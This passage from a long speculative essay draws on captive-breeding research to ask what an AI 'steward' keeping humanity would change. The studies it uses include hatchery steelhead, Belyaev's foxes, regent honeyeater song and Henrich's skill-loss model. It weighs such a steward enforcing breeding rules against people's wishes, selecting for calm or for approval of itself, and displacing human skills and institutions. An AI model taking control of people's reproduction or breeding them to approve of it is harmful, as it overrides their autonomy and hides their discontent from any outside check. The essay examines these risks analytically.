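A capable steward would change most of these requirements. It could do the work itself, which would make Salotti's limit irrelevant, and protect people from many of the disasters that worried Smith. It could also enforce the breeding rules that Marin and Beluffi assumed, even against people's wishes. If it added frozen sperm and eggs from millions of donors, as ferret managers did on a small scale, a few dozen women could in principle pass on more of humanity's variation than everyone on Smith's ship. A steward that kept only the genetic minimum would then keep almost nobody now alive.

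## How does life in captivity change what a population inherits?

A captive population can keep almost all its genetic variation and still change a great deal. In 2007 a large breeding programme for the houbara bustard, a desert bird that falconers hunt, still had up to 98 per cent of its flock's initial genetic diversity, mainly because breeders kept adding new founders. But *Does recognized genetic management in supportive breeding prevent genetic changes* reports that several inherited traits had changed. The more fertile females had left more descendants, and so had the males that courted vigorously and produced a lot of sperm.

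Selection, unlike drift, makes a variant more common because its carriers leave more offspring. Selection therefore tends to change separate populations in the same direction when they live under the same conditions, while drift tends to change them in different directions.

As a rough rule, drift overwhelms selection if a variant's advantage is smaller than 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the population's effective size. In a population with an effective size of 50, a variant that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring spreads or disappears largely by luck. With an effective size of 10,000, selection can act on an advantage 200 times smaller. So a steward that keeps many people to protect their genetic variation also makes it easier for selection to change them.

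### What captivity selects for without anyone choosing

Adaptation to captivity is inherited change that makes a population do better in captivity and often worse outside it. Part of the change comes from relaxed selection, which occurs when a trait stops affecting which animals survive and breed. Chargé, Teplitsky and colleagues (2014) point out in *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations?* that keepers shut out predators, treat diseases, provide unlimited food and often choose the animals' mates. Relaxed selection doesn't push a trait in any particular direction. If sharp-eyed and weak-eyed animals survive equally well, eyesight becomes more variable, and mutations that damage it can build up. Willoughby and colleagues note that the size of the population and the length of its generations can partly offset this build-up.

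Captivity also favours some traits. Lacy, Alaks and Walsh (2013), in *Evolution of Peromyscus leucopus Mice in Response to a Captive Environment*, report this in the white-footed mice from the Illinois bog. In the groups that nobody selected for behaviour, fewer than half the pairs produced a litter in the first generation, but more than 80 per cent did by the ninth. The average time between pairing and conception fell from about 17 days to 7 within five generations.

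After 18 generations, Lacy and colleagues crossed separate groups of the mice, which removed most of the inbreeding. The young mice were heavier again, but the adults still bred as readily as before. The lower weight had therefore come from inbreeding, while the readiness to breed was an adaptation to the laboratory.

Lacy and colleagues suspect that the mice became less choosy, though they didn't test this. Each mouse had only one possible partner for up to 70 days, and a mouse that rejected its partner left no descendants. The usual zoo method of pairing animals by pedigree could have the same effect. A steward that assigned partners to people, even just to preserve their genetic variation, would be selecting against the ability to refuse a partner.

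### The steelhead of the Hood River

Steelhead are rainbow trout that migrate to the sea and return to rivers to spawn. On the Hood River in Oregon, hatchery staff bred returning adults and released the young, which spent most of their lives at sea alongside wild-born fish. Biologists used DNA from the adults that came back to match each generation to its parents and count how many returning offspring each fish had produced in the river.

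In 2007 Hitoshi Araki, Becky Cooper and Michael Blouin reported that each generation of captive rearing reduced steelhead's later reproductive success in the wild by about 40 per cent. Fritsch (2007), in *Presentation on Relative fitness of hatchery and wild steelhead*, quotes their conclusion that even a few generations of domestication may harm reproduction in the wild.

Growing up in a concrete tank might harm a fish without changing its genes, so the design had to separate the effects of rearing from inherited ones. *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild* (Christie, Ford and Blouin, 2014) describes how it did this. Some hatchery fish had two wild parents, and others had one wild parent and one from the hatchery. All of them grew up together, but the second group left only 55 to 60 per cent as many offspring in the river. There was also a difference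 among wild-born fish, which had never been in a hatchery. Those with two hatchery parents had only 37 per cent of the reproductive success of those with two wild parents.

In 2012 Mark Christie and colleagues tested whether the hatchery fish had adapted to captivity or were simply in poor condition. First-generation hatchery fish used as breeders produced almost twice as many returning offspring as wild fish bred in the same hatchery. In the river, first-generation fish did about 15 per cent worse than wild ones. The wild parents that did best in the hatchery had the offspring that did worst in the river. Fish in poor condition should do badly in both places, so this trade-off is good evidence of adaptation.

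Later experiments looked for the cause. *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster* found that the offspring of hatchery fish grew faster in a hatchery than the offspring of wild fish, but survived less well under wild conditions. If the same genes caused both effects, the fastest-growing families should have had the lowest survival in the wild. The results showed some sign of this pattern, but not clearly enough to rule out chance.

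Christie, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding*, bred hatchery and wild-born adults from another Oregon river, the Siletz, in every combination and raised all the young in identical conditions. Young with two hatchery parents differed from young with two wild-born parents in the activity of 385 genes, many of them involved in growth, behaviour and immunity. In mixed families, only five genes differed in activity between young with a hatchery mother and young with a hatchery father, so the mothers' condition is unlikely to explain the 385 differences. The results don't rule out epigenetic inheritance, in which parents pass on chemical marks that affect how genes work without changing the DNA sequence.

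Other rivers give weaker evidence of inherited change. The 2014 review by Christie and colleagues combined 51 estimates from six studies of salmon and steelhead and found that hatchery fish had, on average, half the reproductive success of wild ones. But on the Wenatchee and Umpqua rivers, having more hatchery ancestors made no significant difference. Part of the Wenatchee hatchery fish's lower reproductive success came from where they spawned and how young the males were when they returned. Small samples could also hide an effect. If only 50 fish return and hatchery fish are really 80 per cent as successful as wild ones, chance can produce an estimate from 50 to 130 per cent.

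Fish are also unusually susceptible to selection. Most adult salmon leave no surviving offspring, while a few leave many, so even a slight inherited advantage in the hatchery can matter a lot. The Hood River case shows how quickly captivity can change a population, but few zoo animals are likely to change as fast.

### Zoo animals and laboratory mice

*Offspring survival changes over generations of captive breeding* (Farquharson, Hogg and Grueber, 2021) looked for similar changes in 37,484 breeding records from 15 vertebrate species. It tested whether young animals became more or less likely to reach maturity the more generations their parents' families had been in captivity, after allowing for inbreeding and the parents' ages.

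Farquharson and colleagues found no overall trend in survival across the species. Survival rose over the generations in red wolves, African wild dogs and western swamp tortoises, and fell in Tasmanian devils and black-and-white ruffed lemurs. The responses of a species' closest relatives did not help predict its own. When the researchers excluded offspring with wild-born parents, the effect of the mother's generation became slightly negative in every species, though the overall estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

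The tortoise result is less informative than it looks because no parent in the data was more than one generation from the wild. The apparent trend only compares wild-born parents with the first captive-born ones. All these results also concern survival in captivity. A population adapting to its enclosure might survive better there while becoming less fit for release.

*Effects of Captivity on Response to a Novel Environment* (McPhee, 2003) compared four groups of about 30 oldfield mice, all descended from mice trapped in the same Florida forest. One group was wild-caught, and the others were 2, 14 and 35 generations from the wild. McPhee put each mouse alone in a glass tank with an artificial burrow at one end and food at the other, and filmed it for five minutes.

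The mice two generations from the wild behaved much like the wild-caught ones. Mice at 14 generations explored less than those at two. Mice at 35 generations explored even less, spent more time in the burrow and avoided the middle of the tank. Biologists had generally expected captive animals to become bolder. Behaviour in the burrow and overall activity also became more variable, as expected under relaxed selection.

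However, McPhee's groups descended from different founders, and the 35-generation mice had an average inbreeding of 58 per cent, more than twice that of a brother and sister's child. Inbreeding or drift might therefore explain much of the difference. *Morphological Change in Wild and Captive Oldfield Mice Peromyscus polionotus subgriseus* (McPhee, 2004), a later comparison of the mice's skulls and jaws, found larger changes after more generations, but the changes didn't build steadily on one another. Populations can change a lot without being selected in a particular direction, and McPhee thought relaxed selection was probably part of the cause.

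### Breeding for tameness

Keepers also select animals, sometimes without noticing. Schulte-Hostedde and Mastromonaco observe that some zoo animals get on better with their keepers, flourish in captivity and leave more offspring than others do. Over enough generations, this could make a species tamer even if every keeper wanted it to stay wild.

The best-known deliberate case is the Russian fox experiment, which the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. Keepers tested how silver foxes reacted to people and bred only from the tamest, usually about a fifth of the females and no more than a twentieth of the males. By the sixth generation, some pups whined for attention and licked the experimenters. Lyudmila Trut, who continued the work after Belyaev's death, reported that such pups made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation and 35 per cent of the twentieth. Some foxes also had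 floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, and many people took this as evidence that selecting for tameness alone produces the typical look of domestic animals.

But the foxes came from fur farms. In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced them to farms in eastern Canada that had bred foxes since the nineteenth century, and found that some of the friendliness and white patches were there before Belyaev started, so farmers had already partly tamed the foxes. Lacy and colleagues add that the keepers seem to have chosen which foxes to breed somewhat subjectively, so they may have selected for other traits by accident. These criticisms weaken the claim about ears and coats much more than the claim that selection made the foxes tamer. They also mean that the experiment can't show how long it would take to tame a truly wild fox.

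The white-footed mice show how selection for a pleasant temperament can go wrong. Lacy and colleagues bred for calm because they assumed that backflips were a sign of distress. In the calm groups, flipping almost disappeared within six generations. But females that flipped more were better mothers, with larger litters and heavier young. Over the experiment, the total weight of young that each pair raised grew by about 70 per cent in most of the groups not selected for calm, but fell by 29 per cent in the calm group that survived.

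Lacy and colleagues don't know why mice that flipped bred well, though flipping may be a sign of an energetic mouse. Whatever the reason, they had used a visible behaviour to measure well-being and had bred out something the mice needed.

### How keepers slow adaptation

For a trait such as tameness, geneticists can estimate one generation's change by multiplying two numbers. S is how far the chosen parents differ from the population's average. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait that parents reliably pass on. If the parents are 10 points tamer than average and h² is 0.3, their offspring will be about 3 points tamer than the previous generation. Frankham extended this to t generations:

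total change = h²S × (1 + x + x² + … + x^(t−1)), where x = 1 − 1/(2Ne)

The terms shrink because drift uses up the variation that selection needs.

Keepers can slow the change most reliably by breeding fewer generations. They can delay breeding, or freeze sperm and use it decades later. If they inseminate a tame female with sperm from the original wild population, her young will be about halfway back to the wild average. Using wild sperm again in the next generation leaves about a quarter of the change, and a third round leaves about an eighth. Schulte-Hostedde and Mastromonaco caution that frozen sperm may not stay viable and that eggs are harder to freeze. The wild environment may also have changed in the meantime, so the old genes may no longer suit it.

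Equalizing family sizes can also help. If every pair contributes the same number of young to the next generation, no family can outbreed another. Chargé and colleagues report that this could halve the rate of adaptation, though selection among siblings continues. The benefit may be smaller in practice. Breeding by mean kinship evens out family contributions, but Lacy and colleagues found no sign that it slowed the mice's adaptation, and earlier experiments with fruit flies had the same result.

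Some geneticists recommend splitting a captive population into several small ones. Each loses variation and so adapts more slowly to captivity, but they lose different variants, and keepers can mix the populations again before release. Under Frankham's formula, though, the populations would have to be very small for this to slow adaptation much. Over 37 generations, an effective size of 50 reduces the total change by only about 16 per cent compared with an unlimited population. An effective size of 10 reduces it by more than half, but causes severe inbreeding. Chargé and colleagues say there is very little evidence from real captive populations.

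Some of the change may reverse after release. Dayan, Sard and colleagues (2024), in *A single generation in the wild increases fitness for descendants*, found that the descendants of hatchery Chinook salmon did better after one generation in the wild. Part of this improvement may come from growing up in a river rather than from inherited change. Domestic ancestry needn't be a lasting handicap either. *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* notes that many feral populations, including chickens, grow rapidly.

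All these measures depend on a keeper who wants the animals to stay as they were. Chargé and colleagues note that if a population will never leave captivity, its managers can ignore adaptation to captivity or even encourage it, because well-adapted animals do better there. A steward that never meant to release its humans might reason the same way.

### What a steward might breed into people

Unplanned selection would change people slowly. The mice took nine generations to start breeding much more readily, and nine human generations take about 240 years. People also have few children, and nearly all of them survive where medicine is good, so the intense selection in a hatchery has no close human equivalent.

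Suppose calmness has a heritability of 0.3, somewhat below what twin studies suggest for most personality traits. Suppose also that life under the steward suits calm people slightly better, so they have 5 per cent more children for each standard deviation of extra calm. (About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) Average calmness would then rise by 0.015 standard deviations per generation. After a thousand years, the typical person would be calmer than about 71 per cent of people today, though nobody would notice the change within a lifetime.

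A steward that controlled reproduction could change a population much faster. If it allowed only the calmest fifth of people to have children, average calmness would rise by about 0.42 standard deviations per generation, and the total after two generations would exceed the thousand years of unplanned change.

It could also let every couple have children but choose the calmest of ten embryos for each birth. If it could read the inherited part of calmness perfectly from DNA, this would shift the average by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. Equal family sizes would not prevent this, because the selection would happen entirely within families. Geneticists today are far from this accuracy because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on temperament, but a much more capable AI might come closer. It could also edit embryos to introduce variants that neither parent carried.

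| How the steward affects reproduction | Shift towards calm per generation, in standard deviations | Share of people today who are less calm than the average person after two generations |
|---|---|---|
| No plan, but calm people have slightly more children | 0.015 | 51 per cent |
| Only the calmest fifth have children | 0.42 | 80 per cent |
| Every couple has the calmest of ten embryos | 0.6 | 88 per cent |

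These figures ignore the variation that selection would use up, so they probably overstate the second generation's change a little.

We have no observations of an AI breeding people, so we can only infer from animals what it would select for. A steward that rewarded calm would have to measure it, and would favour any trait that produced a good score. People can be calm because they are contented or because they want very little, so the steward might breed out ambition or curiosity by accident, much as Lacy and colleagues bred out good mothering.

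Approval of the steward could be an even worse trait to select for. Someone pleased with the steward and someone good at hiding resentment might give the same answers, and both would pass on their genes, so selection could produce flattery as easily as contentment. The approving office creatures in *AI 2027* are an extreme version of this.

Even without a breeding plan, the steward would select for cooperation, as zoo keepers do, if it gave better homes to cooperative people and this led them to have more children. However, people in rich countries don't generally have more children than people in poor ones, so comfort might not have this effect. Where everyone has contraception and plenty of other things to do, the people who have the most descendants may be those who most want children. The most predictable result of comfortable captivity might therefore be a stronger desire for children,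 similar to the mice's growing readiness to breed.

An AI strong enough not to fear people would have little need to make them safer to keep by selecting against defiance, and a weaker one might not have the time. Selection for approval seems more likely from an AI that values approval for its own sake. People bred to approve of the steward would probably approve of the breeding too, so an outsider couldn't learn much by asking whether they were content.

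## Which behaviour and knowledge disappear when a population is kept?

A population can keep every gene it started with and still lose much of what its members know how to do. Parents pass on genes at conception, but a young animal picks up learned behaviour only if it spends time with an experienced one, often at a particular age. If a whole generation grows up without that contact, the next has nobody to learn from. Biologists use the word "culture" for behaviour that animals learn from each other and pass on.

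Culture can vanish much faster than genetic variation. Genetic drift removes variation over many generations, but once people stop teaching a craft, it is lost when the last person who learned it dies, perhaps sixty years later.

Having many practitioners helps a craft survive, but does not always protect it. Suppose three people practise a craft in each generation and each independently has an even chance of finding a pupil. The chance that all three fail is 1 in 8. Even if the number of practitioners always recovers to three, the craft has only about a 26 per cent chance of lasting ten generations. With ten practitioners, it has a 99 per cent chance. But a steward could deprive all of them of pupils at once by doing the work better than any human. If each practitioner's chance of finding a pupil fell to one in a thousand, a craft with a thousand practitioners would still have a 37 per cent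 chance of ending with them.

### The Hawaiian crow

The last two wild Hawaiian crows, or ʻalalā, disappeared in 2002, and every ʻalalā alive today comes from a captive flock. In *Changes in vocal repertoire of the Hawaiian crow*, Tanimoto, Hart and colleagues (2017) compared the calls of captive crows with recordings of wild ones. According to the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo (2017), the sample was three of the last four wild pairs, from the early 1990s, and three pairs at a breeding centre.

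The wild crows called more often than the captive ones and had twice as many alarm calls. They also made territorial calls, which the captive birds never did. The sample was small, with three pairs in each group, and a crow that doesn't make a call may still be able to. As Scientific American points out, captive crows have different territories to defend and no predators to warn each other about.

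In December 2016, conservationists released five young male crows on the island of Hawaiʻi. Three soon died, two of them with wounds from the ʻio, or Hawaiian hawk, and the team took the other two back into captivity. Before the next releases, trainers showed the crows a live hawk while playing alarm calls. The eleven birds released in 2017 did much better in their first year, and in 2019 one pair built a nest. But the team had also changed the site and the season and released males and females together, so the training may explain only part of the improvement. Most of the crows later died or disappeared, and hawks were again a suspected cause. In 2020 the team recaptured the last five of the roughly 30 birds it had released.

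The next release was on Maui, where no hawks of this kind live. Maui News' *All five endangered Hawaiian crows thriving nearly two years after Maui release* (2026) reports that all five crows released there in December 2024 were still alive in October 2026. According to Maui Now's *ʻAlalā reach milestones on Maui* (2026), they find native fruit, insects and spiders for themselves but still visit automated feeders like those in their old aviaries. One pair has nested in two seasons without producing a chick.

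The Maui crows have also become so territorial that managers dropped a plan to add two more birds. No wild crow taught them this, so at least some of the behaviour probably needs only suitable forest to defend. But young crows may need to hear the old territorial calls from adults to learn them. No living adult can make those calls, so the trainers have only recordings to work with.

### A songbird with the wrong song

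Experiments with another bird, the regent honeyeater, suggest that recordings may not be enough. This songbird once roamed south-eastern Australia in flocks of hundreds, but fewer than 250 remained in the wild after farmers cleared much of its woodland. A young male can't learn his song from his father, who stops singing while raising chicks and chases his sons away before they start to sing. He has to find another adult male to learn from, which was easy in a flock but is now often impossible.

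Crates, Langmore and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird*, classified the songs of 146 wild male regent honeyeaters seen between 2015 and 2019. About 27 per cent sang something other than their region's usual song. Eighteen males, or 12 per cent of the total, sang none of their own species' songs and sounded like wattlebirds, friarbirds, currawongs or other neighbouring birds. These 18 had fewer males of their own species nearby, and at least four were more than 100 kilometres from the nearest known male.

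Males with unusual songs were less likely to have a mate, but once a pair nested, the male's song made no difference to whether chicks fledged. The songs may not be why these males lacked mates. *Conserving avian vocal culture*, a later review, notes that males with unusual songs tend to live where there are few potential mates.

The zoo population had lost the song completely. Keepers founded it with nestlings taken from the wild in 1995, then housed each year's young together, away from the adults. The young males apparently learned from one another and grew up singing a short, simple song much like the warbling of a wild juvenile, which became a tradition in the zoo population. *Zoo-bred female birds prefer songs of zoo-bred males* describes mate-choice experiments in which captive females favoured the zoo song over the wild one. Released birds of either sex might therefore struggle to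 pair with wild ones, and most have failed to.

In 2019 Taronga Zoo in Sydney acquired two wild male regent honeyeaters that still sang the full song of the Blue Mountains. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) describes three seasons of attempts to teach that song to young males. In the first season, nine young males heard recordings of 25 wild males from sunrise to sunset, and thirteen others lived with one of the wild males as their tutor. None of them learned the song. The tutor had too many pupils, and they spent much of their time practising with each other.

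In the second season, recordings failed again, even with groups of only four or five. But when each wild male had four pupils and recordings were played as well, all eight pupils learned the song. Four of them became tutors the following year, when another 19 young males learned it without recordings. By the end, 32 males, or 42 per cent of those in the zoo population, sang songs statistically indistinguishable from the wild one. Smithsonian magazine's *This Critically Endangered Bird's Song Was About to Disappear* puts the share at more than half today.

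Group size may not be the only reason the first live tutor failed. He joined his group late, after the oldest birds had gone two and a half months without an adult to copy. The zoo had to fit the experiment around its breeding work, so the groups differed in other ways too.

The full song effectively disappeared from the wild during the tutoring. *Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2024) reported that 5 to 10 per cent of Blue Mountains males sang a version with half the syllables before 2020, and that 50 to 75 per cent had sung it each year since. Its singers became more likely to find mates as it spread, so much of their earlier disadvantage seems to have come from being unusual.

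Keepers are therefore teaching zoo birds a song that most wild birds no longer sing, which could at first make it harder for the zoo birds to pair. The tutors hope that wild chicks will learn the old song from released males. BirdLife Australia's *A record-breaking Regent Honeyeater release season* (2025) describes the release of 69 zoo-bred birds that October. Some evidence suggests that hearing wild song helps the birds themselves. Taronga's *Regent Honeyeater study*, which followed 285 released birds, reports a 75 per cent chance of survival for fledglings that had heard it and 63 per cent for those that hadn't. But the birds' upbringing also differed in other ways, and The Star's *Teaching the tune of survival* (2026) says researchers don't yet know how the newly tutored males fare.

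The honeyeaters' short song works well enough because most males now sing it, just as a language works for anyone whose neighbours speak it. If everyone in a kept human population replaced their old languages with a new one, they would still understand each other, but they would lose access to what earlier speakers had said. An outside observer who looked only at how well people got on would not notice the loss.

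### Learning the way

Whooping cranes came even closer to extinction than regent honeyeaters, with fewer than 25 birds left in the 1940s. In 2001 conservationists began building a second migratory population in the eastern United States. No crane there knew a route, so pilots in ultralight aircraft led captive-bred chicks about 1,300 miles from Wisconsin to Florida. After that first autumn the cranes flew without help. Because they were all raised the same way and their parents were known, biologists could separate inherited ability from experience unusually well.

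*Social learning of migratory performance* (Mueller, 2013) analysed eight years of these flights. According to the University of Maryland's *Whooping cranes stay the course when they follow a wise old bird*, one-year-olds flying without older birds strayed an average of 97 kilometres from the straight line between their summer and winter homes, while those flying with older birds strayed less than 64. A group with an eight-year-old kept 38 per cent closer to the line than a group of one-year-olds. Larger groups did no better than small ones, and being related to a good navigator didn't help.

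Cranes can learn a route by flying behind a bird that knows it, so one experienced crane was enough for a whole group. Young honeyeaters seem to need a tutor's individual attention, and one tutor could not teach thirteen of them. Human skills differ in the same way. One guide can lead a large group over a mountain pass, but a violin teacher can take only a limited number of students.

The cranes learned a migration route from the aircraft but little else, and they had trouble breeding. The US Fish and Wildlife Service later ended the flights in favour of rearing methods with less human involvement. By then there were adult cranes for young birds to follow. Of eight captive-reared juveniles released in 2025, one died before migrating and seven reached the wintering grounds, according to the International Crane Foundation's *EMP field team annual report 2025* (2026). Observers saw all seven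 with or near other cranes along the way. Older cranes have begun wintering farther north than the aircraft led them, and younger birds have followed, so the tradition can adjust as conditions change.

Rebuilding a migration takes far longer when no animal knows the way. Hunters and diseases from domestic sheep wiped out many herds of bighorn sheep in the American West in the late 1800s, and wildlife managers later restocked the empty ranges with sheep from herds that still migrated. Jesmer, Merkle and colleagues (2018), in *Is ungulate migration culturally transmitted?*, put tracking collars on 129 sheep from four herds more than 200 years old and on 80 sheep that managers had just moved. In the old herds, between 65 and 100 per cent of the sheep migrated. Only seven of the 80 newcomers did, and all seven had joined herds that managers had re-established three decades earlier.

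The newcomers came from migratory herds, so they presumably had whatever genes migration requires, but they didn't know the place. Sheep migrate to eat plants just as they sprout, which happens later at higher altitudes. Jesmer and colleagues compared each animal's movements with those of two imaginary sheep, one that wandered at random and one that always knew where the best food was. By this measure, sheep in the old herds knew about twice as much as the newcomers. Differences in how spring growth spread across the landscapes did not explain which herds migrated.

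To see how such knowledge builds up, Jesmer and colleagues added 58 sheep and 189 moose from populations about 10 to 110 years old. The older the population, the better its animals followed the new growth and the more of them migrated. *Sheep Teach Each Other How to Migrate Long Distances* (Goldman 2018) reports that a newly moved herd of sheep may need 50 or 60 years before half of it is proficient. Moose, which are more solitary, may need a century or longer. These figures come mostly from comparing populations of different ages, since nobody has tracked one herd for that long, but both species show the same pattern.

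The sheep need seven to nine generations, of about seven years each, to recover what a lamb with a knowledgeable mother learns in its first year. Each generation keeps what its parents discovered and adds a little.

### Fear, inherited and learned

Northern quolls are small Australian marsupials that hunt insects, lizards and other small animals. They also eat cane toads, which are poisonous and have spread across the north of the country. In 2003 conservationists moved some quolls to islands without toads, cats or dingoes.

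In *The perils of paradise*, Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018) gave quolls food that they could reach only by putting their snouts through a hole. Some of the holes had dingo or cat fur around the edge. Quolls caught on the mainland avoided the predator scent, and so did their captive-born young. Quolls from a population that had spent thirteen generations on an island did not avoid it, nor did their captive-born young.

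If quolls learned to fear dingoes by meeting them, the captive-born young of island and mainland mothers should have been equally fearless. They were not, so unless the mainland mothers somehow taught their young in captivity, the fear was inherited and the island population had lost it through natural selection.

Jolly and Phillips (2020), in *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens*, suggest why the island quolls lost their caution so quickly. Without predators the quolls multiplied, and within four years there were more than the island could feed. A quoll that kept stopping to watch for danger would have eaten less than a bold one, so selection would have worked directly against caution. That should remove a trait faster than if it had merely stopped being useful. The crowding is well documented, but the rest of the explanation is still a hypothesis.

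Conservationists learned about this loss through failed releases. Before releasing island quolls in Kakadu National Park in 2016, they trained the animals to avoid cane toads, the one thing they knew the quolls needed to relearn. Mongabay's *Release the cats* (2022) reports that the training worked but the release failed because of dingoes.

Other species lose their defences more slowly or not at all. California ground squirrels can still recognise rattlesnakes after more than 70,000 years apart from them, according to *Overcoming the phantoms of the past*, a paper on island snakes. One explanation is that animals keep their old fears as long as some predator remains, because general wariness is still useful. *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti-predator traits* applies a similar idea to fenced reserves, and Jolly and Phillips suggest letting a few predators in. They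 also suggest culling or providing extra food to reduce the advantage of boldness.

In many animals, fear is partly inherited and partly learned. In the 1980s the psychologists Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found that laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys did not fear snakes until they watched another monkey panic at one, either in person or on video. Monkeys that saw a video edited to show the same panic at flowers did not learn to fear flowers. Rhesus monkeys seem to inherit a readiness to fear snakes, but they become afraid only after seeing another monkey's fear.

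Trainers can use this inherited readiness. In an experiment reported in 2007, Debra Shier and Donald Owings exposed young captive prairie dogs to a ferret, a rattlesnake and a model hawk before release. Those trained with an experienced adult became warier than those trained without one, and more of them were alive a year later. Every generation raised in captivity needs such training again, but it can work within weeks as long as the readiness survives. If selection has removed the readiness too, as it apparently did in the island quolls, managers may have to breed it back in from another population.

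Thirteen human generations would take about 350 years, and well-fed people would not face the pressure to become reckless that the quolls did. But humans learn most of their useful caution, such as which mushrooms are poisonous or when river ice is safe to walk on, and a protected population could lose this learned caution in a single generation.

### The kayaks of north-west Greenland

Humans have lost knowledge in this way without any steward. In the mid-nineteenth century the Polar Inuit of far north-west Greenland, who numbered a couple of hundred at most, had none of the kayaks, bows or fish spears that other Inuit used. Caribou and Arctic char lived nearby, but people had no good way to catch them. In a 2011 essay, the anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich blame an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older people who knew how to make these tools.

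The survivors were skilled hunters with good reason to want a boat, but they did not reinvent the kayak. In the early 1860s a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, and taught them to make kayaks and the other tools again. The survivors' new kayaks were broad, like those of Baffin Island, and did not resemble the slim ones other Greenlanders built, which is good evidence that they learned from the visitors.

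The cause of the original loss is less certain. Europeans had visited only occasionally, so the dates are rough. The climate was also cold, and people beside a sea that is frozen for most of the year may give up boats they rarely use. But the Polar Inuit promptly took up the kayak again when someone showed them how, so it can't have been useless by then.

An Inuit group that had lost skills such as kayak building recovered because other Inuit, living separately, had kept them. A steward that kept all humans in a single group would remove this safeguard. One visitor can do even more for a group's skills than for its genetic variation, because a good kayak builder can teach a whole village.

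### Do small populations forget?

In 2004 Henrich published a model of how population size affects skill. Each generation of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most copies are worse than the original, and α measures how much worse the typical copy is. Copies also vary, because people make mistakes and occasionally hit on an improvement, and β measures how much. The best of N copies will on average be better than the typical one by β(ln N + 0.577), where ln is the natural logarithm. The population's skill therefore changes in each generation by

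change in skill = β(ln N + 0.577) − α

If N is large, someone will probably equal or surpass the old master, and the next generation can copy that person. If N is small, even the best pupil tends to fall short, and the skill declines until it is simple enough for the group to maintain. The smallest number of learners that can sustain a skill is

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to sustain it |
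|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | about 620 |
| 9 | about 4,600 |
| 12 | about 91,000 |

Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed to sustain a skill by about 2.7. By this estimate, eight billion people could sustain skills with a difficulty of up to 23, a million people up to 14, and a thousand people up to 7.5.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, with a much simpler set of tools than mainland Australians had. Archaeologists had found that the Tasmanians' ancestors once made bone tools and ate fish, but later stopped. Henrich argued that the population had become too small and isolated to maintain its more difficult skills.

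In 2016 Krist Vaesen and three colleagues criticized this whole line of work in detail. They objected that in Henrich's model learners copy the best practitioner in the entire population, whereas hunter-gatherers mostly learn from their parents and other relatives. If people learn only within the family, a larger population brings much less benefit. They also argued that the evidence doesn't fit the model. Among farming and fishing societies on Pacific islands, larger populations have more kinds of tools, but among hunter-gatherers the best predictor of a complex toolkit is usually a harsh or risky environment. The Tasmanians may have stopped making bone tools and eating fish because they had better uses for their time.

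Henrich and others replied that people often learn the basics at home and then improve by copying someone better. Experiments give this reply some support. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The larger groups were better at preserving the complicated net design. But a game lasting about an hour, with at most 16 people in a group, can't establish what happened to 4,000 Tasmanians over thousands of years.

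The critics give good reason not to treat N* as the minimum size of a kept population, because α and β are very hard to measure for any real skill and N* is extremely sensitive to both. But they do not show that a small group could keep everything a large one knows. The American government's standard classification lists 867 occupations, so a thousand working adults could supply little more than one person for each. Every accident or early death would then threaten to end a line of work, no matter how people learn.

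### What writing can and can't keep

Written records let knowledge survive even when one generation fails to pass it on to the next. If nobody practises algebra for a century, people can still learn it from a textbook, provided they can read. Humans can preserve maps, recipes, proofs and medicine dosages this way, but honeyeaters and sheep cannot. A kept human population with a good library would therefore be much better able to keep its knowledge than these animals are.

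Practical skills are harder to recover from written records. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. The design had been published, but the only teams that got one to work had been in contact with people who had already built one. Their advice covered details that the inventors had not known were important, such as the length of a particular wire.

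Sometimes even practitioners don't know why their methods work. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more about a decade later, few records remained and almost all the staff had left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process, but the product was no good. They eventually discovered that modern purification was removing an essential impurity from one of the ingredients. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded it.

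A language can survive on paper, but it has to be spoken to keep changing or to be anyone's mother tongue. Hebrew had no native speakers for well over a thousand years before Jewish settlers in Palestine revived it in the late nineteenth century. Jews had continued to pray, study and write in it throughout that time, so the settlers could learn it from teachers as well as texts. Most languages have no such literature, and many have no written form.

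People deprived of a language can make a new one. In the late 1970s Nicaragua opened schools that brought together deaf children who had no sign language in common. Within a few years they had created one, and younger children who arrived later made it more elaborate. A generation of humans raised apart from all others would probably create a language too, but they would not recover English or Swahili, just as the zoo honeyeaters did not recover the song of the Blue Mountains.

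Institutions depend on use even more than skills do. A judge can learn the law from a legal code, but a court also needs witnesses who expect a fair hearing and clerks who refuse bribes. Each of them behaves this way partly because the others do. If a steward settled all disputes for a century, people could read how courts used to work and still have no reason to trust a new one. The same would be true of banks and town governments.

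A steward that wanted people to keep such abilities would have to let them go on practising. At the Ise shrine in Japan, carpenters rebuild the main buildings every twenty years, which lets young carpenters work alongside those who did it last time. An apprentice there can work slowly without harming anyone, but surgeons can learn only by operating on people, some of whom would have been safer if the machine had operated. Preserving human surgery would therefore mean accepting some avoidable injuries and deaths, much as a reserve manager who lets in a few dingoes accepts that they will eat some quolls.

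## Why does conservation outside the wild so often fall short?

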